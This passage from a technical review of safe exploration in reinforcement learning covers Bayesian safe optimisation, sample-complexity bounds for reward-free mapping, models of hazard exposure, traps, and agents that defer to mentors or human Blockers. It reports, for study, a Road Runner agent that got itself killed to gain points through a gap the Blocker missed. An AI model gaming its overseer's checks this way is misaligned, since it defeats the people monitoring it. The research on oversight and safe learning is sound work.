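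- In the third test, the agent tuned four control settings of a simulated quadcopter, which had to fly to a point two metres up and hover there without dropping below half a metre. ITL and VTL again found good settings faster than SafeOpt.

ITL and VTL had no violations in any of the 25 quadcopter runs. EIC, a method that does not enforce safety during learning, averaged 1.6 violations in its first 50 trials. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary practice, because the experiment used β = 10, which is far more cautious than the 2 or 3 that engineers often choose.

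GoOSE failed to expand its safe set properly in the one-dimensional and quadcopter tests, although it had been faster than SafeOpt in the paper that introduced it. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the failure partly to GoOSE's reliance on an oracle, which may propose a distant option that turns out to be poor. GoOSE can then measure nearly everything in the safe set while trying to certify that option as safe.

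The breadth of the target space matters too. On the island, ITL with the full set A spread its measurements along the whole shore, much as SafeOpt did, because the agent could never rule out that some point just offshore was safe and had an excellent view. Weighting each target by its probability of being the best safe option concentrated the measurements towards the reef, and the agent found the best view sooner. The unweighted version was faster in tasks where the safe set was harder to enlarge.

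Another simulation is relevant to the earlier problem of a safe plateau behind a ring of steep ground. The safety function was a wave with three safe peaks, and the agent began with certified options on two of them. ITL found the third within 100 measurements, while SafeOpt did not. A method that certifies neighbours by distance cannot get past an unsafe gap, but ITL's model assumed a wave, so measurements on the known peaks gave information about the third. The best place to measure was a known peak rather than the edge of the gap. A wrong assumption about the wave could have led the agent to certify an unsafe option, and a rover would still have had no safe way across the gap.

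### When the agent must learn how it moves

In all these cases the agent knows how to get to the point it wants to measure. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) considers a car or drone that does not know exactly how it will respond to its controls. It plans a route to an informative state using one of the models that the data still allow, and checks that the route is safe under all of them. If it arrives, it takes the measurement. If it drifts off course, the difference between the planned and actual routes shows that the model was wrong. So the agent gets useful information on the way even if it never reaches its destination.

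Prajapat and colleagues offer both strategies within one framework. The exhaustive version learns the dynamics well enough for any task the agent could safely carry out, while the goal-directed version learns only enough to earn close to the highest possible reward. They prove that both finish in finite time and keep the agent safe with high probability, without returning it to a starting point between attempts. They tested the framework on simulated car racing and on a drone subject to aerodynamic effects.

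*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated district heating system that has to keep running while its controller learns. The controller seeks out uncertain operating conditions while trying to keep production costs low. Like SageMPC, it stops exploring when a cautious plan costs about as much as an optimistic one. In the simulation, it stayed within its safety limits and saved about as much as a controller with full knowledge of the system.

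To keep the computation manageable, Boca de Giuli and colleagues treat only the last layer of the neural network as uncertain and assume the rest is correct. The controller therefore doesn't explore to find errors in the earlier layers. If the heating system behaves in a way that those layers cannot represent, the controller may stop exploring when its safety limits are less reliable than it estimates.

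### Hazards outside the target space

VTL doesn't choose observations to learn about anything left out of the target space. Suppose the rover could learn about a crater H, to one side of its route, from a safe point R. The score at R has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with H, but no correlation with T, P or Q. If T is the only target, measuring R doesn't reduce the target's variance, so the rover never goes there. If H were also a target, measuring R would reduce the total variance by 0.8²/1.1 = 0.58, and VTL would choose R before P.

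Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, prove a similar property for a method that designs experiments to support a particular decision. Parameters that don't affect the decision don't affect which experiment is chosen. In tests on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses, Go and colleagues found that a much wider range of experiments led to near-optimal decisions than was apparent from methods without a goal. This is useful for safety because the experimenter can pick the least dangerous of these experiments. But if the stated objective for a drug covers only its concentration in the blood, the method won't select experiments for what they reveal about the drug's effect on the liver.

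Giving a hazard a low priority can be nearly as bad as omitting it. When the target space is too large to handle at once, Hübotter and colleagues suggest drawing a few targets at random each round. They sketch a bound in which the uncertainty at a point falls as if the agent had taken only about

K · p · n / 2

measurements, where K is the number of targets drawn per round, p is the probability that a draw lands near the point, and n is the number of rounds. With ten draws per round and 1,000 rounds, a region that receives 2% of the draws counts as having 100 measurements, and one that receives 0.1% counts as having five.

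The designer can guard against this by adding more of the environment to A, but this requires a larger information capacity and more measurements. When A includes everything the agent can reach, ITL becomes the exhaustive mapper again. Short of that, the designer can add the hazards they suspect, but the agent will measure a hazard nobody suspects only if it is correlated with something in A.

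## How many tasks a map must serve to repay its cost

Making a full map exposes an agent to more harm at first. Whether the map later prevents enough harm to make up for this depends on how many tasks follow and how much a goal-directed agent carries over from one task to the next.

### The price of a full map

Theorists usually measure exploration in episodes, which are attempts of H steps each. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the largest acceptable shortfall in a policy's expected reward. Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes to prepare for any possible task, and they proved that no algorithm can do much better. Learning one task that the agent knows from the start takes only about SA/ε² episodes. Both figures leave out constants, logarithms and powers of H. In an environment with 1,000 states, a full map therefore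 takes about 1,000 times as many episodes as a single task.

Later work confirmed the size of this gap. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for one task at any accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved that a full map needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, which an existing algorithm achieves. Both expressions contain H³, so a full map takes about S times as many episodes as one task.

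These results allow the transition probabilities to change between steps of an episode. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) showed in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* that if the probabilities stay the same and the total reward is at most 1, the number of episodes needed to build a map hardly depends on H. It still grows as S², where S is the number of states.

### Where the extra factor comes from

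Jin and colleagues' proof starts with a single state from which each action leads to one of many others, all with nearly equal probability. An agent that knows which of these states are rewarded needs to learn only one number for each action, its expected reward. Without that knowledge, it has to learn each action's probability of leading to every state, because a later task could reward any combination of them.

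Suppose an action leads to one of 100 places, each with a probability of about 1%, and a known task rewards reaching any of 50 of them. The agent needs about 64 trials to estimate its chance of reaching a rewarded place with an average error of five percentage points. If the task could reward any subset of the 100 places, the agent has to keep the error small even for the subset whose probability it estimates worst. Reducing that worst error to an average of five points takes about 6,300 trials, roughly 100 times as many.

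The proof then places many such states at the end of a branching path that the agent already knows how to follow. A later task can put a high reward on any one of them, so the agent has to learn all the probabilities at every state. One factor of S therefore comes from the number of states the agent must learn about, and the other from the number of places each action can lead.

### A known list of tasks

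Most agents will never face every conceivable task. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020), an agent explores without rewards and then performs N tasks. The paper's algorithm, UCBZero, needs about log(N) · SA/ε² episodes, again ignoring powers of H, so going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only triples the estimate.

UCBZero gives every action in every state a high initial score. Each time the agent takes an action, UCBZero moves that action's score towards a bonus plus the best score available in the next state. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats the action in that state. Since the agent always takes the action with the highest score, it heads for places it has rarely visited, even if they are several steps away. Afterwards, it learns a policy for each task from the same exploration records.

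For a single task, UCBZero has the same bound as the reward-guided algorithm it is based on. Zhang, Ma and Singla conclude that pursuing reward may not speed up learning and is probably needed only to limit the reward lost during learning. For an agent among hazards, that loss can include the harm. UCBZero, like the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, has no safety constraint. Zhang, Ma and Singla prove that it keeps trying every action in every reachable state throughout exploration, long after it has learned where the action leads.

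In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of episodes needed for a moderately long list of tasks to about SAH³/ε², the same order as for one known task. But this holds only if the allowed error ε is very small, because their bound has a second term, S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε, that dominates at ordinary accuracies. Ridel and Cohen cut this term to S²AH⁴/ε, which can still be large. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible reward), the main term is 400,000 episodes and Ridel and Cohen's second term is 400 million. The best bound for a full map is 40 million, so at this accuracy the theory gives no reason to prefer the list.

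*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes the second term for an agent that knows its M tasks in advance. In each phase, the algorithm draws tasks at random and runs the policy that looks best for each under an optimistic estimate. It then runs those policies again and uses the fresh data to make a cautious estimate of how well it can do each task. Tasks with a wide gap between the two estimates get more weight in the next phase. Data from the first runs, but not the repeats, improves a single model of the environment shared by all tasks, so work on one task helps with the others.

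The table compares the three approaches for M = 50, using the same environment and ignoring constants and any other logarithms:

| Approach | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learn each task separately | M · SAH³/ε² | 20 million |
| Learn the listed tasks together | log(M) · SAH³/ε² | 1.6 million |
| Make a full map | S²AH³/ε² | 40 million |

If the agent starts afresh for each task, the map breaks even at 100 tasks, which is the number of states, S. If the agent learns the tasks together, the map breaks even only when log(M) reaches S, where M is the number of tasks. Here that means about 10⁴³ tasks. Chen and Zhang's lower bound also grows with log(M) until it reaches S, so no better algorithm could change this result much.

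All these figures describe the worst case, and an algorithm can need far fewer episodes in practice. Chen and Zhang tested their algorithm on random environments with ten states, five actions and six steps. It needed about 1,240 episodes for 4 tasks and 3,153 for 128, an increase by a factor of 2.54. For an error of 0.1, the expression SAH³/ε² gives more than a million episodes even for one task. The advantage over mapping was also less clear than the theory suggests. With 16 tasks, Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm had a lower average error than Chen and Zhang's at two of the nine episode budgets tested.

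### When the tasks are unknown

Having many tasks is therefore a weak argument for a full map if someone can list the tasks. The overview *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three cases in which one dataset has to serve several purposes. An engineer wants a robot arm to do dozens of jobs, a regulator checks a system against several safety criteria after the data have been collected, and researchers reanalyse a drug trial for outcomes they had not specified at the start.

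The engineer can list the tasks before exploration begins, but the regulator may not be able to. Li and colleagues' result holds even if the agent doesn't see the tasks beforehand, as long as there aren't too many and nobody chooses them in response to the data. A regulator whose criteria come from existing law would probably meet this last condition, but one who looks through the records for suspicious patterns and then writes a criterion to test them would not.

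The same applies to an engineer who watches an agent misbehave and rewrites its reward function. Each new version depends on what the agent did before, so a guarantee for a fixed list of tasks no longer covers it, but a guarantee for a full map does. The extra exploration, a factor of S, is therefore easiest to justify when people will choose new tasks based on what they have learned.

### Environments with shared structure

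The comparison changes if the agent can generalize between states. In a linear Markov decision process, a known list of d features describes each state and action, and the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of these features. Even if there are infinitely many states, the agent can learn about one from others with similar features.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, give an algorithm that prepares an agent for any task in such an environment with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, provided ε is small enough. They also prove that even one known task can require about d²H²/ε² episodes. Both bounds grow with d², so in the worst case, knowing the task in advance may reduce the number of episodes by some factors of H at most. The bounds differ by a factor of H³, or 1,000 when each episode has ten steps (H = 10), but Wagenmaker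 and colleagues expect better proofs to close this gap.

The algorithm explores directions in the space of features and collects less data on directions that are hard to reach. In the hardest linear environments, a single task requires the agent to explore every direction, and the agent can use the resulting data for all other tasks.

This is consistent with the gap between S²A and SA. An ordinary table of states is also a linear process, with a separate feature for every state and action, so d = SA. But the d² lower bound comes from harder environments than tables with the same number of features. In a table, the agent can still explore less by concentrating on what its task needs.

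If ten known features determined how a rover moves, the exploration needed to make a map would depend on those ten features rather than on the number of squares. A map would then be worth making even for a few tasks. But if the rover's designers left out a feature, such as the depth of loose sand, the rover would generalize wrongly from one slope to another.

### A break-even in harmful contacts

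These bounds apply to the number of episodes, not the number of violations. SWEET limits the expected harm during reward-free exploration, but its theorem doesn't give the number of tasks after which the map has prevented more harm than mapping caused. A simple model can show what that number depends on.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 cells, of which 20 are hazardous. The agent can recognize a hazard only by entering its cell, after which it remembers the hazard and stays away. Each task has a 5% chance of taking the agent through any given cell, independently of other cells and tasks. Exposure is the number of times the agent enters a hazardous cell.

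Mapping means entering every cell once, so it costs 20 contacts. A goal-directed agent misses any particular hazard throughout K tasks with a probability of 0.95ᴷ, so its expected number of contacts is

20 · (1 − 0.95ᴷ).

The goal-directed agent averages a total of 1 contact after one task, about 8 after ten and about 18.5 after fifty. The average approaches 20 but never reaches it. Under these assumptions, goal-directed exploration never leads to more contacts than mapping, however many tasks follow, because either agent enters each hazardous cell at most once and the mapper enters all of them.

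The result changes if contacts during mapping do less harm, perhaps because an operator watches the rover and stops it when trouble starts, or because the rover moves slowly while mapping. If each mapping contact does a quarter of the usual harm, making the map does as much harm as 5 ordinary contacts. The expected number of contacts for the goal-directed agent is 4.5 after five tasks and 5.3 after six, so mapping is the less harmful option from the sixth task onwards.

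More generally, if a mapping contact does a fraction r of the usual harm and a task visits each cell with probability p, the map becomes cheaper once

K > ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p).

The number of hazards cancels out, because it affects both sides equally. The table gives the first task at which the map is cheaper:

| Harm of a mapping contact | Task visits 1% of cells | 5% of cells | 20% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
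| One-tenth of usual | 11th | 3rd | 1st |
| One-quarter | 29th | 6th | 2nd |
| One-half | 69th | 14th | 4th |
| Nine-tenths | 230th | 45th | 11th |

A map is therefore hard to justify for an agent with narrow tasks unless the agent can make it very gently. Even then, mapping would lose this advantage if the rover could move just as slowly and under the same supervision while doing its tasks.

The number of tasks a map must serve also depends on how much the tasks overlap. If every task uses the same 50 cells, the goal-directed agent meets only one hazard in total, on average, so even the gentle map, at 5, never reduces total exposure. Independent visits are a reasonable assumption for a rover sent to scattered targets, but not for a delivery robot that drives the same corridor every day.

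### Forgetting and moving hazards

In the model, the agent also never forgets a hazard. Suppose instead that a goal-directed agent forgets everything between tasks, as it might if nobody saved its records, while a mapper keeps its map in a file. The goal-directed agent then makes an average of one contact per task. Even if mapping contacts do full harm, the mapper's total harm equals the goal-directed agent's after 20 tasks and is lower from the 21st. If the goal-directed agent forgets each known hazard with a probability of 10% between tasks, the mapper's total is lower from the 26th.

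Forgetting has the opposite effect if the mapper forgets as well, which can happen when a neural network stores the map. At the same 10% rate, both agents end up making about 0.7 contacts per task, because they lose hazards from memory as fast as they rediscover them. The mapper does better at first, but its advantage shrinks by 14.5% with each task. Over all future tasks, the map prevents at most

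20 · 0.05 / (1 − 0.9 · 0.95) ≈ 6.9 contacts,

for which the mapper paid 20. A gentle map at a cost of 5 is still worthwhile, but only from the ninth task instead of the sixth.

Moving hazards have nearly the same effect as forgetting by both agents. If each hazard has a 10% chance of moving to a random cell between tasks, the map again prevents about 6.9 contacts in total, because an old record doesn't protect the agent from a hazard that has moved. If every hazard moves after every task, the map helps only with the first task and prevents one contact. The mapper could survey the area again, but the new survey would add contacts of its own. Saving the map in a file prevents forgetting, but the map still becomes outdated when hazards move.

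## Harm that cannot be undone, and learning about hazards without contact

The break-even model assumed that the agent survives every hazard it meets. If a single contact destroys the agent, it cannot map hazards by running into them, and a fatal mistake on the first task prevents it from doing any later tasks. The agent then has to learn about hazards without contact or leave part of its environment unexplored.

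### Traps and the ergodicity assumption

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by following a suitable policy. Such an environment has no traps, so a mistake could delay a rover but would not end its mission.

The same assumption can take less obvious forms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that many theorists assume the agent is returned to its starting point at regular intervals, as it is in episodes of reward-free exploration. Others judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater performs perfectly, because nothing it could do would improve its position.

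Plaut and colleagues use a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why an agent in an environment with traps needs either prior knowledge or outside help. The agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied a very general learner in a world with traps. Their theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. The environments may change over time and need never repeat a state.

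The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it, each with at least some fixed probability ε of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses every such opportunity. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the term does not suit a chess program. It also fits less well if engineers have simply blocked the agent's access to everything that could destroy it.

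The theorem needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. The value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. Under this assumption, the agent never settles into near-perfect reward forever. An agent that did so would have nothing to gain from further exploration.

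The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting the chance to try something, such as driving over a cliff, but tries it only a finite number of times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments.
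4. In the second environment, it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value stays below that.
5. A computer program could describe the second environment, so the agent is not optimal in every such environment, which contradicts the starting assumption.

If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this limit is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Since the agent never stops trying, its chance of surviving forever is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

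One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Although it bothered him that he could never settle the question, he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

### Agents with narrower guarantees

The agents in the theorem have the goal of maximizing reward, but they explore exhaustively because their guarantee covers every computable environment, including ones where an action that has repeatedly caused harm eventually brings a large reward. Giving an agent a task therefore does not limit its exploration if the agent must also rule out every possible improvement.

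The theorem does not apply to SafeMDP and GoOSE because their guarantees are much weaker and do not include finding the best option outside the region they can safely reach. It is therefore not an argument against exhaustive mapping in general. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could be asymptotically optimal and still behave cautiously for its first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, can reasonably stop exploring. In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to it never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets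 nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better by staying with action 0. It may miss a large reward, but the same reasoning would keep it alive if some untried actions were fatal.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The mentor could be a person or an existing system that its users trust. When Mentee does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

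Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. It estimates how much its beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's behaviour would change if the mentor took over for m steps. It then defers with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, η · G(m, k)/m},

where the sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and the user sets η. The weights in front add up to 1, so β is always a valid probability. Using estimates from the last few steps makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control long enough to complete a useful stretch.

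Cohen and colleagues prove that β falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor would from the same position. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot forever. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible.

Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares held dispensers, which usually gave a reward of 1, and others held traps, which gave −30 at every step after an agent entered one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

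In this experiment, the mentor already had a complete map of the traps, so the result shows how an agent can use such knowledge but not how to acquire it safely. Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, and that depends on the mentor being safe.

Mentee's guarantee has the weakness that Plaut and colleagues criticize, because it compares the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. They instead compare the total reward each would collect from the same starting state, so all the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap counts against it. Their algorithm asks for help unless the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar state. They prove that the agent's average reward shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero, even with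 infinitely many states and no resets.

This result mainly assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar states, much as the Lipschitz rule extends safety from one place to its neighbours, and that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) had shown that, in general, an algorithm must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

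The number of requests can also be very large. It grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask about 32,000 times if n is 1. If n is 10, it would ask about 534,000 times, so the mentor would make more than half the decisions.

### Neural networks that forget catastrophes

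An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard may later return to it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the value of each action from stored experience. Once a DQN agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of it. As the network keeps training on this experience, its estimates for the dangerous states drift, and the agent eventually goes back to them. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting.

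Lipton and colleagues built a simple game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the problem. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more reward higher up, but falls to its death if it goes past the top. The DQN agent quickly learned to stay away from the edge. With further training, it began moving right wherever it was, because reward increased in that direction, and it fell off again. In Cart-Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, the DQN agent continued to have catastrophes, at a rate that eventually became constant.

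Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same problem in the video game Pong. They declared the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone and gave the agent a large penalty for trying to enter it. To find out why a trained agent kept trying, they removed the randomness from its choices, switched off further learning, or did both. The table shows the average number of attempted catastrophes per episode:

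| Agent's choices | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Not random | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both cases. This strongly suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Another agent had mastered Pong, but its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

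These results seem to favour continued broad exploration, since an agent that concentrates on its task stops seeing the hazards it needs to remember. But the network needs repeated training on examples of the hazard, and those examples can come from a file. Lipton and colleagues used this in a method called intrinsic fear. A second network, the fear model, predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The system permanently stores the states that preceded each catastrophe, and half of the fear model's training examples come from this store. The agent then learns from

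target = (usual estimate of future reward) − λ · (predicted probability of catastrophe),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the fear model's warning had to cover 20 steps, because a five-step warning came too late to keep the pole from falling. On Atari, the method reduced deaths and raised the score in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it raised the score without reducing deaths. Training the DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not help, so the agent also had to learn about the states leading up to them. The fear model learned from real catastrophes, so the method is useless against a hazard that destroys the agent on first contact.

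Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, removed the need for that first contact. They gave a network 38 short examples of approaching danger and 38 of moving safely. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last few observations resembled the dangerous examples. In a simulated world where danger ended the episode without any other signal, an ordinary agent survived an average of 115 out of a possible 150 steps, while an agent with the penalty at medium sensitivity survived 135.

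However, these agents earned an average task reward of at most about 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy. An older kind of fear model, which evaluated single images instead of short sequences, reduced survival to 61 steps. It penalized the agent constantly, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly. Sanchez and colleagues did not test whether their agents would forget the danger after long training.

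### Human blocking

Saunders and colleagues also tried to prevent catastrophes from the start by having a person check every action. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over permanently. The agent could still lose what it had learned about a dangerous action, but the Blocker would stop it from taking that action.

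The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the catastrophe zone. The Blocker did less well in Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases a bird. Dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but it also let the agent replay that level for extra points. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, a situation the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

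The method needs a hazard that a person can recognize just before it happens, and an environment slow enough for the person to react. It also takes a lot of human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempted catastrophes). An agent that already avoided the zone might attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, and the same training would then take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with agents that explore widely and aggressively, because they give the Blocker examples sooner and their attempted catastrophes do no harm while a reliable person is there to block them.

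### Judgments of hypothetical behaviour

A person can also judge actions that the agent has only simulated. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to generate hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The system learns to predict rewards from these labels, and the agent uses the predictions to plan.

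ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence. The first contains behaviour whose predicted reward is most uncertain, and the second contains behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled. The third contains the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal mistakes that an agent would exploit. The fourth contains the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, so that the person can confirm what is unsafe. The system therefore searches for hazards deliberately, but only in its model.

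Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a flat square with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to questions about behaviour the agent had carried out learned to recognize none of them, because the agent rarely went near the trap in training. Their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time. An agent trained on a narrow task can therefore learn nothing about a hazard it will meet in its next task.

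The test conditions favoured ReQueST. A program that knew the correct answers stood in for the person, and in this environment the method could generate questions about any position, including those the agent could not have reached in training. Reddy and colleagues also trained the environment model on random movements, which can take the agent into unsafe states. They argue that later tasks can reuse the model, which spreads this harm over many tasks, and that safe demonstrations by people could replace the random movements.

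*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports a test of ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world. The people provided 160 hours of safe exploration and ten hours of feedback. The agent had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, and close to none if mistakes by the human explorers are excluded. Those mistakes matter if the environment is real, because the method moves part of the exposure from the agent to the people exploring.

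### Safety policies trained in simulation

An agent can make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator if one is available. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained one policy only to avoid danger and another to reach goals. Their approach relies on the laws of motion usually being the same everywhere, so a drone that can recover from a tilt in one place can also do so in a place it has never been.

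They trained the safety policy first, in a simulator that could place the system in any situation, and kept it fixed while the other policy learned the task, so that this learning could not overwrite it. At every step, the system estimated how many steps the safety policy would need to return it to a stable condition, using the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. In Cart-Pole, the safety policy took over when this estimate rose above 70 steps and gave back control when it fell below 30. The safety policy also took over when the cart or pole got too close to its limits.

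| | Cart-Pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of exploration per run | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Number of runs | 12 | 9 |
| Mistakes in the worst run | 27 | 7 |
| Mistakes in the best run | 0 | 0 |

A mistake in Cart-Pole meant dropping the pole too far or leaving the track, and with the drone it meant tilting too far or leaving its permitted space. With protection, the Cart-Pole agent learned to reach about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent that ignored safety. Some goals were close to the ends of the track, where the safety policy kept the cart from going. Setting both thresholds at 30 steps eliminated mistakes in every run, but the agent then reached very few goals. The drone reached almost as many goals with protection as without it.

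The number of mistakes depended heavily on the pretraining. One Cart-Pole safety policy had no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another had more than 25. Every Cart-Pole mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means it took over too late. In a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely beforehand, a sign that they had been trained on too few similar situations. Wide coverage in the simulator thus made narrower exploration safer afterwards. But both phases used the same simulated systems, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes would occur if the simulator were wrong.

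### Policy priors

Wendl and colleagues allow for a simulator that is partly wrong. The cautious prior policy in their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps expected harm within a budget under every model of the environment that the designers consider plausible. Unlike SWEET with its baseline policy, SOOPER can switch to this policy partway through an episode. Before each action, the algorithm checks whether

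(cost so far) + (pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come) < budget.

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3. If the estimate is 5, the agent follows the prior policy instead.

SOOPER improves its policy inside a model it learns from real data. Simulated episodes end whenever the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives only the reward that the prior policy is expected to earn. This encourages the agent to find routes that are safe enough to complete without help. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. It therefore pursues its task and enlarges its set of safe policies at the same time, whereas many earlier methods first explored without a task.

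Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode and that its average performance approaches the best possible. In five simulated tasks where the prior policy came from a slightly wrong simulator, it was the only method tested that met the safety constraint in all of them. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout and by the end earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy.

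The guarantee can fail if the true environment lies outside the range of models the designers considered, and like SWEET's guarantee, it limits only expected cost. The agent also starts again from a safe position after each episode, a restriction that Wendl and colleagues say future work should remove. Such a reset is possible for a model car after a bad run, but not for a rover in a crater on Mars.

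## Red teaming: broad coverage against targeted tests

Unlike a rover, a red team looks for violations. It accepts contact with failures during testing so that the developer can fix them before users or attackers run into them.

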